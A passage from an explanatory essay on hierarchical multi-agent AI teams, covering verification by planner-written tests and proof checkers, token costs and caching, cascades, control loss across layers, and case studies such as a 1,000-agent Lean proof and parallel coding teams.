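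In at least 45% of all failures, and 62% of those by the flagship models, the model had seen the problem but failed to fix it. When agents approve one another's work, a planner therefore needs both an instruction to look for errors and a rule for what to do when it finds one, such as rejecting the report or assigning the subtask again.

### Tests written by the planner

A planner can write rules for checking results before the work starts. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes tests for every subtask along with the instruction. Some tests are short programs that check, for example, the format or value of a result. Others are plain-language questions for a checking model.

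A result must pass all its tests before the next executor can use it. If it fails, the executor that produced it gets the error message or explanation and tries again, up to three attempts in all. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan based on what went wrong, and the work restarts from the beginning. The system allows up to five such rounds.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the much smaller GPT-4o mini for the executors and the checker. They compared VeriMAP with a team that had no checks and one with a general checker, which saw the subtask's instruction but had no tests from the planner:

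| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini alone | GPT-4.1 alone | Team, no checks | Team, general checker | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions on news articles) | 61.2% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 81.1% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 27.0% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.0% | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
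| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 25.0% | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

When the work was divided without checks, the team solved far fewer school mathematics problems than its small executor model did alone. VeriMAP more than made up for this loss. On every benchmark, its small executors, with a GPT-4.1 planner, matched or beat GPT-4.1 working alone, though the lead was only three of 74 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and two of 500 on Olympiads.

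One Olympiad problem asks whether some number $x$ can never solve this equation, whatever the value of $a$:

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

Solving for $a$ gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$, so in both systems the executor gave both numbers as answers. But at $x = -2$ the numerator is also zero and the equation holds for every $a$, so only 2 is correct. The general checker was given only the previous step and accepted both numbers. VeriMAP's planner had supplied the result of an earlier step and a short program to test the answer. The program rejected −2, and the executor corrected its mistake.

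Tests like this still miss a lot. Xu and colleagues counted how often each system accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one, apparently as a share of all tasks:

| Benchmark | Wrong but accepted, general checker | Wrong but accepted, VeriMAP | Right but rejected, general checker | Right but rejected, VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 18.8% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval | 13.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 18.6% |
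| BigCodeBench-Hard | 71.6% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Olympiads | 65.4% | 55.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, the team with the general checker solved 28.4% of the tasks, and its checker accepted the wrong programs for all of the other 71.6%. VeriMAP, which ran about 14 program tests per task, accepted far fewer wrong programs but also rejected many correct ones. On MultiHopRAG, where almost all of VeriMAP's tests were questions for a model, it accepted slightly more wrong answers than the general checker.

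The Olympiad result shows the limit of this method. VeriMAP accepted wrong answers to 55% of the problems, almost all of those it failed to solve. A planner that misunderstands a problem is likely to write tests that contain the same misunderstanding, which is the shared fault $c$ in the formula above.

Results also depend on the planner's own skill. With o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it scored only 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, compared with 84.4% for Sonnet 4 alone.

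### Outside checkers

Some checkers don't depend on the planner's understanding of the task. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. A test suite that someone else wrote before the work began can check software in a similar way.

A reliable outside checker makes it possible to use executors that are often wrong. Suppose an executor's attempts are right with probability $q$. The checker accepts every right attempt and catches a share $d$ of the wrong ones, and the executor keeps trying until an attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted result is right is:

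$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-d)}$$

The table compares a weak executor with a strong one:

| Share of wrong attempts caught | Executor right 30% of the time | Executor right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 95% |
| 80% | 68% | 99% |
| 99% | 98% | 99.9% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Almost a third of the weak executor's accepted results are wrong when the check is mediocre, but with a perfect check they are as trustworthy as the strong executor's. The weak executor then only needs more attempts, 3.3 on average compared with about 1.05 for the strong one. This is one reason large teams of agents have done well at formal mathematics, where a planner can give a small lemma to any executor and accept a proof that passes the check without reading it. Anthropic's agents, for example, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean could check.

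But a checker can't supply an answer that no executor finds. Attempts by the same model are seldom independent. If a problem is beyond the model, $q$ is zero and more attempts won't help. The team that assigned more than 80 executors to each of two hard Putnam problems also had a proof checker, but many of the executors got stuck at the same point.

A checker can also pass work that is wrong in ways it doesn't check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Someone still has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Test suites are weaker, because they cover only a sample of inputs and can themselves be wrong. Kimi K3's special case passed every test because one of the tests was faulty. It helps to keep the tests where executors can't edit them and to hold some back until the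 end.

In the contract review, a program can confirm that a quoted clause appears in the contract, so it would catch any clause a small executor invented. A report of "not found" is harder for a program to confirm. The planner could have a larger model reread a sample of the contracts with that result, but the sample would have to be large. If the model reread 20 and found no mistakes, the error rate among the rest could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

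## What a hierarchy costs in money and time

Having a larger model reread contracts adds to the cost, as do the planner's instructions, the executors' reports and every retry. Working out whether a hierarchy saves money requires counting the tokens each model reads and writes and multiplying them by that model's prices.

### The bill for 200 contracts

For a job with $n$ subtasks, the total cost is:

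$$C = P + n\,(c + k + r\,c')$$

Here $P$ is the cost of the planner's own work, including writing instructions and combining reports. An executor's attempt at one subtask costs $c$, and checking the result costs $k$. A share $r$ of the subtasks needs redoing, at a cost of $c'$ each. Each cost is the number of tokens read times the price per token read, plus the number written times the price per token written.

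Suppose each executor in the contract review reads 30,000 tokens and writes 1,000, while the planner reads 200,000 and writes 25,000. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50. One contract then costs 28 cents with Fable and 0.35 cents with Haiku. The planner costs $2.60 on Fable.

| Arrangement | Planner | 200 readings | Redoing a tenth with Fable | Total | Total at Haiku 4.5 prices |
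|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable throughout | $2.60 | $56.00 | none | $58.60 | $58.60 |
| Fable planner, Haiku executors | $2.60 | $0.70 | none | $3.30 | $9.60 |
| The same, with some rereading | $2.60 | $0.70 | $5.60 | $8.90 | $15.20 |

The last column shows how quickly such calculations go out of date. It uses the previous small model's prices of $1 and $5 per million tokens, as listed in Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku*. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, the new model costs about 75% less to run on average. That saving is smaller than the prices suggest, partly because the new model uses slightly more tokens for the same task.

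At the new prices, the small executors cost almost nothing. The planner accounts for nearly 80% of the $3.30, and redoing 20 contracts with Fable costs eight times as much as reading all 200 with Haiku. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends this combination, with Fable or Opus planning and Haiku doing the subtasks.

Anthropic charges half price for requests sent in batches, which aren't answered immediately, so work that can wait is cheaper with either model. If an executor can read its contract in a single request, the 200 readings cost $28 with Fable and 35 cents with Haiku.

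### Paying for the same text again

These sums count each token once, but an agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every step. If an executor reads a 30,000-token contract in five equal portions, the model processes 6,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and so on up to 30,000 at the fifth, or 90,000 in all. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

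Caching reduces this cost. The company that runs the model stores text it has already processed, and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. Ali and colleagues give a formula for the average price of reading a token:

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p\,\left(1 - h(1 - \kappa)\right)$$

Here, $p$ is the normal price, $h$ is the share of tokens that come from the cache, and $\kappa$ is the cached price as a fraction of the normal one. The paper assumes that $\kappa$ is about 0.1. At Anthropic, $\kappa$ is 0.1 for Haiku 5.5 but only 0.025 for Fable 5.2.

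Caching narrows the price gap between the models. A million cached tokens cost 20 cents with Fable and one cent with Haiku, a ratio of 20, compared with 80 for uncached text. If 90% of the text comes from the cache, the ratio is about 52, ignoring the surcharge for storing text. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable for uncached text but the same for cached text. Using a smaller model for an executor that takes many steps with a long history therefore saves less than the list prices suggest.

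Anthropic also charges five times as much for the whole Haiku request, including any cached text, when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. An executor that reads one contract stays well below this limit, but one that kept reading contracts in the same history would exceed it on the fourth.

Fresh context windows can save money even if every agent runs on Fable. Suppose a single agent reads 30 contracts one after another, taking five steps for each. On average, its history contains about 450,000 tokens of earlier contracts, which cost 9 cents to read from the cache at every step. That adds 45 cents per contract to the 28 cents for reading the contract itself, and separate executors avoid this extra cost.

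### When small executors stop paying

Suppose a small executor's attempt costs $c_S$, a large one's costs $c_L$, and the large model redoes every failure. Small executors save money if $c_S + k + r\,c_L$ is less than $c_L$, which means:

$$r < 1 - \frac{c_S + k}{c_L}$$

If checking were free, Haiku would save money on the readings until Fable had to redo almost 99% of them, or about 88% at Haiku 4.5 prices. The failure rate therefore matters little if the system catches every failure cheaply.

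Checking the work can easily cost more than the work itself. If Fable redoes a tenth of the contracts, Haiku saves money only if each check costs less than 24.85 cents. Having Fable reread a contract and write a 200-token verdict costs 24.8 cents. Checking all 200 contracts this way would bring the total cost of reading them to $55.90, compared with $56 if Fable had read them all in the first place.

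A narrower check costs much less. If Fable looks only at the quoted passage, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100, the check costs 1.2 cents per contract, or $2.40 in total. But it can't verify a report of "not found", which has no passage to quote. Having Fable reread a sample of 20 contracts with that result would cost about $5. Having Haiku read every contract again would cost another 70 cents, but it may miss the same clauses because it's the same model.

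Failures that nobody catches don't appear on the bill at all. Let $u_S$ and $u_L$ be the shares of wrong results that remain after checking with small and large executors, and let $D$ be the damage from one wrong result. Small executors are then worthwhile only if:

$$(u_S - u_L)\,D < c_L - c_S - k - r\,c_L$$

With a tenth of the contracts redone and no other checking cost, the right side is about 25 cents. If a missed clause costs the buyer $1,000, small executors are worth using only if they cause at most one extra miss in about 4,000 contracts. They save about $50 over the whole review, far less than a single extra miss would cost, so a careful legal department should probably pay for the larger model. Small executors make more sense for a company that processes millions of low-stakes documents, or for work such as formal proofs, where a reliable check costs little.

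### Trying the small agent first

In a cascade, a small model tries a task first and, to save money, escalates it to a larger model only if its own answer seems inadequate. Ali and colleagues mention FrugalGPT and RouteLLM as two systems that reduce costs by sending easier questions to cheaper models.

The savings depend on how well the system recognises bad answers. Suppose Haiku misreads 20% of the contracts, the check wrongly rejects 5% of its correct readings, and Fable gets every contract right. If the check itself costs nothing, the results are:

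| Share of Haiku's errors caught | Contracts passed to Fable | Cost of all readings | Wrong readings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | $2.94 | 40 |
| 50% | 28 | $8.54 | 20 |
| 90% | 44 | $13.02 | 4 |
| All | 48 | $14.14 | 0 |

A check that misses more wrong answers lowers the bill because fewer answers get a second reading. A developer who watches only the cost could mistake this for an improvement.

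A small agent could also do the planning and call a large planner only when it gets stuck. In the contract review, this would cut the cost of planning from $2.60 to about 3 cents, or 16 cents with long prompts. With planning at 3 cents, an all-Haiku team would cost 73 cents. If a Fable planner and new Haiku executors then redid each failed job for $3.30, starting with the all-Haiku team would be cheaper than starting with Fable as long as fewer than about 78% of jobs failed.

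However, a bad plan may not look like a failure. If a Haiku planner's instructions name the wrong clause, the 200 reports it gets back will still look tidy, and it will have no obvious reason to escalate. *AM-Bench*, the benchmark of incomplete instructions, likewise found that agents seldom ask for clarification. The $2.57 saved on planning is small compared with that risk.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a compromise in which a small executor does the whole task but can consult a larger model, the advisor. The advisor reads the shared context and replies with a plan, a correction or an instruction to stop. It can't use tools and typically writes only 400 to 700 tokens. Developers can limit the number of consultations.

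According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor decides when to consult the advisor. The software supplies the context, so the executor doesn't write a question and can't mislead the advisor by framing one badly. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* suggests consulting the advisor before committing to an approach, when an error keeps coming back, and before declaring the task complete. Asking before every major decision and at the end makes the arrangement depend less on the executor recognising its own mistakes.

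On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Sonnet 4.6 alone scored higher, but the Haiku pair cost 85% less per task. The pair failed on nearly 59% of the questions. If a perfect check identified those failures and sent the questions to Sonnet, the total cost would be about 74% of using Sonnet from the start, reducing the saving from 85% to about 26%.

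Anthropic also reports that an Opus advisor raised Sonnet's score on a programming benchmark by 2.7 points while lowering the cost by 11.9%. However, Sonnet used reasoning when it ran without the advisor, and had reasoning turned off and a special prompt when it ran with the advisor, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from the advisor.

Even short advice can be expensive if the advisor has to read a lot first. At Fable's prices, reading a 30,000-token contract and writing 550 tokens of advice costs 26 cents, only 2 cents less than having Fable do the whole job. An advisor is better value when the executor has a long task and needs help with only a few decisions.

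### Measured overheads

The contract calculations assume that dividing the work adds little cost beyond the planner's $2.60, but real teams of agents have often used far more tokens than single agents.

Anthropic found in 2025 that its single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams of agents about 15 times as many. Teams therefore used almost four times as many tokens as single agents. That difference doesn't measure coordination overhead alone, because the tasks weren't the same and people may have given the teams harder ones.

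A mixed team can use more tokens and still cost less. If a team uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single large agent, with the same balance of reading and writing, it breaks even when a share $s$ of its tokens goes to a small model that is $q$ times cheaper:

$$3.75\left((1 - s) + \frac{s}{q}\right) = 1$$

Anthropic's Research system used Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Opus's list price is five times Sonnet's, and at that ratio the system would have had to send about 92% of its tokens to Sonnet to break even. With a price ratio of 80, as between Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, the share would fall to about 74%.

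Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 285% for teams with a planner, which took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Turns vary in length, so the teams may not have cost 285% more.

They also report that successes per 1,000 tokens fell from 67.7 for single agents to 21.5 for teams. The unit can't be whole tasks, since that would mean solving a task with about 15 tokens. It may be percentage points of success. Teams and single agents solved almost the same share of tasks, so teams would have used about three times as many tokens. Yet the researchers say they gave both the same number of reasoning tokens. The two token counts must therefore include different things, such as messages between agents, which makes the threefold drop hard to convert into a price.

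Other teams have used fewer tokens than one agent. In the experiment by Żywot and colleagues, an 8B agent with reasoning used about 19,500 tokens per question, and the 8B team used 43% fewer. The single agent kept resending its growing history, while the team's planner worked from a short summary. But a single agent can also keep a summary, and the researchers didn't test one that did. Without reasoning, the single agent used about 10,100 tokens, within the team's range of 9,100 to 11,700. Much of the apparent saving therefore depends on which single agent the team is compared with.

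### Savings from better orchestration software

Ali and colleagues tested how much the software around a model, which they call the harness, affects cost. The harness controls what enters the model's context window, which tools the model gets and when the agent stops. They ran 22 office tasks on six models, first with an older harness and then with a new one, keeping the tasks, prompts, models and judges the same.

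With the new harness, the average cost per task fell from 21 to 12 cents and the number of tokens from 14,200 to 8,800. The score for completed work rose from 0.78 to 0.81, which the researchers treat as no real change, given only 22 tasks. The results differed between stronger and weaker models:

| Model | Change in cost | Change in average quality score | Score on delegation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
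| Palmyra X6 | −52% | +0.079 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −39% | +0.073 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | −33% | +0.050 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | −47% | +0.028 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | −61% | +0.010 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | −44% | −0.031 | 0.42 |

The three weaker models became 44% to 61% cheaper but hardly better, and Qwen became slightly worse. They also did poorly when they had to start other agents and combine those agents' results. This is a reason not to make a small model the planner just because it is cheap, although these results are weak evidence of how well the same model would work as an executor.

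There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the savings. All the authors work for Writer, which sells the new harness and the Palmyra model. They compared the harness with Writer's own previous software, which sent a long, fixed prompt again at every step. A competitor's harness might have been much harder to beat. They also ran the baseline only once.

The dollar amounts also look too high for the number of tokens. Twenty-one cents for 14,200 tokens is about $15 per million, which is what Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output and five times what it charges for input. Most of the tokens agents use are input, so their average price should be much lower. The percentages are more believable, since the number of tokens fell by a similar 38%. But the researchers priced all input tokens without cache discounts, which would have lowered both bills and could have made the saving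 larger or smaller.

Ali and colleagues conclude that the harness affected cost more than the choice of model. Switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest saved 36% with the old harness, while changing the harness and keeping the same model saved 33% to 61%. That conclusion depends on the models they chose, whose costs per task ranged only from 16 to 25 cents. The choice of model matters far more between Fable and Haiku, whose prices differ 80-fold.

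### The longest chain sets the time

Money adds up over all the agents, but time doesn't, because executors can work at the same time. If subtask $i$ takes time $t_i$ and enough executors are available, the elapsed time is the length of the slowest path through the task's graph:

$$T = \max_{\text{paths}} \sum_{i \in \text{path}} t_i$$

Suppose planning the contract review takes 2 minutes, comparing the findings takes 1 minute and writing the summary takes 2. Most contracts take 3 minutes to read, but one has long annexes and takes 12. With 200 executors working in parallel, the review takes $2 + 12 + 1 + 2 = 17$ minutes, although the agents together do more than ten hours of work. Making the other 199 executors twice as fast wouldn't shorten the review. Splitting the long contract among three executors, at 4 minutes each, would cut it to 9 minutes.

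The more executors a planner waits for, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow. If each executor has a 1% chance of getting badly delayed, a planner waiting for three is delayed 3% of the time, while one waiting for 200 is delayed 87% of the time. Anthropic's Research system had this problem in 2025, when a single unfinished search could block the whole team.

Cascades save money but can take longer, since the large model starts only after the small one has failed. If Haiku takes 3 minutes to read an ordinary contract and Fable takes 5, a contract that needs both takes 8. At a 10% failure rate, some of the 199 ordinary contracts will almost certainly need both. This doesn't delay the review if one executor reads the long contract, because that takes 12 minutes anyway. But if three executors share the long contract, the second readings become the slowest step, and the review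 takes at least 13 minutes instead of the 9 it would take without them.

Parallel work can still save a lot of time. Anthropic reports that research time on complex questions fell by up to 90% after the executors began working in parallel and each began using several tools at once. That is the best case, and Anthropic doesn't give an average.

In Żywot and colleagues' experiment, the 8B team took 7.9 seconds per question without reasoning, compared with 21.8 seconds for a single 8B agent and 32.9 for a single 32B agent. The team's tool calls ran one after another, so its speed came from shorter prompts and a smaller model rather than from running calls in parallel. Turning on reasoning in the planner added only 0.6 seconds, because the planner then needed fewer steps. Turning it on in the executors added 6.1 seconds, because they reasoned at each of about three successive calls and the delays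 added up.

The same principle applies to Fable's fast mode, which costs twice as much. In the contract review, using it only for the planner would add $2.60 and could cut the planner's time from 5 minutes to about 2, if the planner spends most of that time writing. Using it for 200 Fable executors would add $56, and nearly all of that would go to speeding up readings that already finish before the slowest one.

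## How many agents and how many layers

In the contract review, all 200 executors report to one planner, so the span is 200 and the depth is one. A much larger job needs either a wider span or more layers, in which some planners direct other planners.

### Counting the layers

If every planner directs $s$ agents and there are $L$ layers of delegation, the bottom layer has $s^L$ executors. A hierarchy with $N$ executors therefore needs about this many layers, rounded up:

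$$L \approx \log_s N = \frac{\log N}{\log s}$$

If each planner directs ten agents, 1,000 executors need three layers of planners. The top planner directs ten planners, each of which directs ten more, and each of those 100 directs ten executors. That makes 111 planners, so about a tenth of the agents only manage others.

If each planner directs more executors, the hierarchy needs fewer layers, but each planner has to write more instructions and read more reports. In the earlier cost example, the planner handled 225,000 tokens for 200 contracts, or 1,125 per contract. At that rate, just under 900 executors would fill a million-token context window.

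The planner's time may set a tighter limit. If an executor takes time $t$ to finish a subtask, and the planner takes time $\tau$ to read the report and write the next instruction, the planner can keep at most about $t/\tau$ executors busy. At three minutes per contract and five seconds per report, that is 36 executors. With more than that, executors would spend part of their time waiting. The planner can keep more executors busy if the subtasks are longer or if ordinary software handles the routine reports.

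### What each layer loses

In the 1967 paper *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson used "control loss" between layers of management to explain why companies don't grow without limit. He assumed that each layer carries out only a share $a$ of what the layer above intended, so a share $a^L$ survives after $L$ layers. If $a$ is 0.9, three layers preserve 73% of the original intent and ten preserve 35%.

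There are many ways to organise about 1,000 executors:

| Span | Layers | Executors | Planners | Intent preserved if $a = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 35% |
| 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 341 | 59% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 111 | 73% |
| 32 | 2 | 1,024 | 33 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 90% |

The flattest team comes out best in the table only because $a$ is the same for every span. A planner with 1,000 executors has less time for each instruction than one with ten, so it probably loses more per layer.

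A simplified version of the model shows how control loss limits size. Suppose an executor costs $c$ and produces work worth $v$ when it does exactly what the principal wants, or $v a^L$ at the bottom of $L$ layers. Ignoring the cost of planners, adding another layer pays as long as:

$$a^L > \frac{c}{v} \cdot \frac{s - 1}{as - 1}$$

With a span of ten and $a$ at 0.9, a company whose workers produce twice what they cost should have at most six layers. If they produce 100 times what they cost, the limit is 43 layers, more than any organisation could use. Control loss therefore limits the number of layers less when executors are cheap, provided that misdirected work is useless but harmless.

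The formula also assumes that the lower layers learn what the principal wants only from the layer above. That is often true of people in a large company, but software can attach the original request to every instruction, as *HTN-Orchestrate* does. An executor ten layers down can then read the request, so the loss need not grow with depth.

Williamson's formula also omits the recovery of lost intent. If a check restores a share $\rho$ of what each layer loses, the share that survives a layer rises from $a$ to $a + \rho(1 - a)$. With $a$ at 0.9 and $\rho$ at 0.8, each layer preserves 98% and ten layers preserve 82%.

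The value of $a$ is hard to estimate for AI agents because each detail of the intent either survives a hand-over or disappears, rather than the whole intent shrinking evenly. In *AppSci-Bench*, planners lost the name of a data field in 23% of the builds with attached files. If three layers each lost it that often, the name would reach the bottom layer 46% of the time. If each layer instead passed on a file with the exact specification, the name should almost always arrive.

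Extra layers also make corrections slower and less reliable. To review 20,000 contracts, a top planner might direct 100 middle planners with 200 executors each. If one executor notices a consent clause, the finding has to go up through its middle planner to the top planner, then down through another middle planner to reach an executor in a different group. That takes four steps, compared with two under a single planner. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the finding reaches that executor 66% of the time instead of 81%.

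### A law for the number of turns

Kim and colleagues reached a much lower limit by counting the turns a team needs to finish a task. They fitted this formula for $n$ agents:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

Because the exponent is greater than one, doubling the number of agents more than doubles the number of turns. With a fixed budget, each turn gets fewer tokens. The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning, a limit they call a "hard resource ceiling".

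The formula implies the following at the study's average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt:

| Agents | Turns | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 877 |
| 3 | 24 | 204 |
| 4 | 36 | 132 |
| 10 | 157 | 31 |
| 1,000 | About 400,000 | 0.01 |

Ten agents with 31 tokens per turn could hardly do anything useful. But the curve is smooth and has no cutoff at three or four agents, so the limit depends on the token budget. Giving 1,000 agents the same 204 tokens per turn that three agents get would take about 80 million tokens.

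The formula is also an unreliable basis for predictions about large teams, because the main experiment had only one to four agents. The researchers fitted the curve to the averages for each arrangement, and it matches them closely ($R^2 = 0.974$), but the number of turns also depends heavily on the type of team. With three agents, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and teams of peers averaged 26.1.

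Kim and colleagues attribute the exponent of 1.724 to the number of possible conversations. A group of $n$ peers has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 agents. A planner with 999 executors has only 999 links, and the team's model calls grow in proportion to $n$ if the rounds and steps stay the same. The exponent may therefore describe teams of peers better than hierarchies.

The researchers' own test with up to nine agents doesn't show a firm ceiling at four either. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, planner-led teams gained less and less as they grew beyond five agents. They left open whether much larger groups could organise themselves into useful hierarchies or would spend most of their effort communicating.

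### One lead and 999 helpers

In November 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with a team far above that ceiling. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, so the agents had to put known mathematics into a form a computer could check.

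A smaller team had already done this in September. According to Anthropic, the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements to prove. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents rarely had to edit the same one. A researcher occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

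For the November run, Zhang, Peng and colleagues replaced the platform with general-purpose tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch in Git, a system that tracks and combines changes to files. All the agents shared a database. The researchers told the lead to divide and assign the work, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks. They gave no other guidance on how to organise the team, though the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

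| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Who set priorities | Agents, with occasional instructions from a researcher | Lead agent, later also the helpers |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph of statements | Database and Git |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
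| Lines of proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that in the first ten minutes of the run, the lead created five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. The lead then divided the 60 statements the team had to prove among groups of 16 or 17 helpers.

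After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The helpers considered 47 others too hard for the time available, so the lead postponed those and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes and then returned to the postponed ones. Over time, the helpers began to create subtasks and start on them without waiting for the lead.

The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had estimated the chance of proving it at below 1%. Once the team had proved nearly everything else, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split any piece that was still too large, which produced a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. According to ixbt.com, the team proved the theorem after 28.4 hours, and the whole proof passed Lean's check 18 minutes later.

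The run might have been shorter if the lead had assigned more helpers to this theorem earlier, since the rest of the proof depended on it. But when the lead postponed the hard statements, it had little evidence that the team could prove this one at all, and proving the easier statements first guaranteed some progress.

### Why the ceiling did not apply

The budget is the simplest explanation. The team wrote about 2 billion tokens, roughly 400,000 times the average budget per attempt in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Even if the turn law held for 1,000 agents, they would need 80 million tokens to have as much per turn as a team of three, and this team wrote about 25 times that. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because the studies counted different kinds of tokens.

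The database also greatly reduced the need for messages. A helper could record a finished proof once, and any other agent could look it up. The lead could check the state of the project without reading 999 reports, which at 1,000 tokens each would have filled a million-token window in a single round. This probably explains how one agent could have a nominal span of 999. Later, helpers chose their own subtasks, so the lead no longer had to write every instruction.

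Lean prevented the loss of intent that Williamson described, which at $a = 0.9$ would have preserved only 35% of the intent after ten levels of subtasks. Every subtask was an exact mathematical statement, and Lean checked that the pieces proved the statement above them. A helper could still waste time by choosing a false or useless subtask, but it couldn't change what the team was proving without Lean detecting it. The team had only one lead and its helpers, so a deep tree of subtasks doesn't require an equally deep hierarchy of agents.

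The agents also had a good deal of help dividing the work. They received the 60 statements, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof route and 47 proved lemmas from the September project. The run shows that agents can divide and finish a very large job once someone has laid out the main stages, but it is weaker evidence that they could have found those stages themselves.

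The experiment also doesn't show that 1,000 was the best number of agents. The November team had a newer model and more starting material than the September team, so we can't credit its higher speed and shorter proof to its size alone. It also used more agent-hours, unless the September team averaged more than about 109 agents. A fair test would give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model, materials and total number of tokens.

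Large teams also hit hardware limits. When Zhang and colleagues put 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They needed separate machines to use 1,000 agents.

### Teams without a planner

Agents that share a record may still need a planner. Cursor started with a flat team, in which agents of equal status used one shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that an agent had to lock this file before changing it, so that two agents wouldn't claim the same task.

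At Cursor, agents kept the lock on a shared file too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. If each agent needs the lock for a share $h$ of its working time, at most $1/h$ agents can make progress at once. If the lock was the only cause of the slowdown, each agent would have needed it for a third to half of its working time.

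Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but a change failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more reliable, but the agents still made little progress. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a complete feature.

Separating the roles solved most of these problems. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers picked up tasks and finished them without coordinating with one another. After each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. With this structure, hundreds of workers wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, compares the arrangement to Claude Code's subagents.

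Another flat team of about the same size did much better. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The team had no planner. Each agent chose what to do next, usually the most obvious remaining problem, and claimed it by creating a text file in Git.

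The difference in locking probably mattered. At Cursor, every agent needed the same file, so they had to wait for one another. In the compiler project, each task had its own lock, so two agents blocked each other only if they tried to take the same task. The models also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the locks contributed.

The compiler agents also used tests to find out what needed doing. There were hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could pick a different failing one and try to fix it. That stopped working when they began to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

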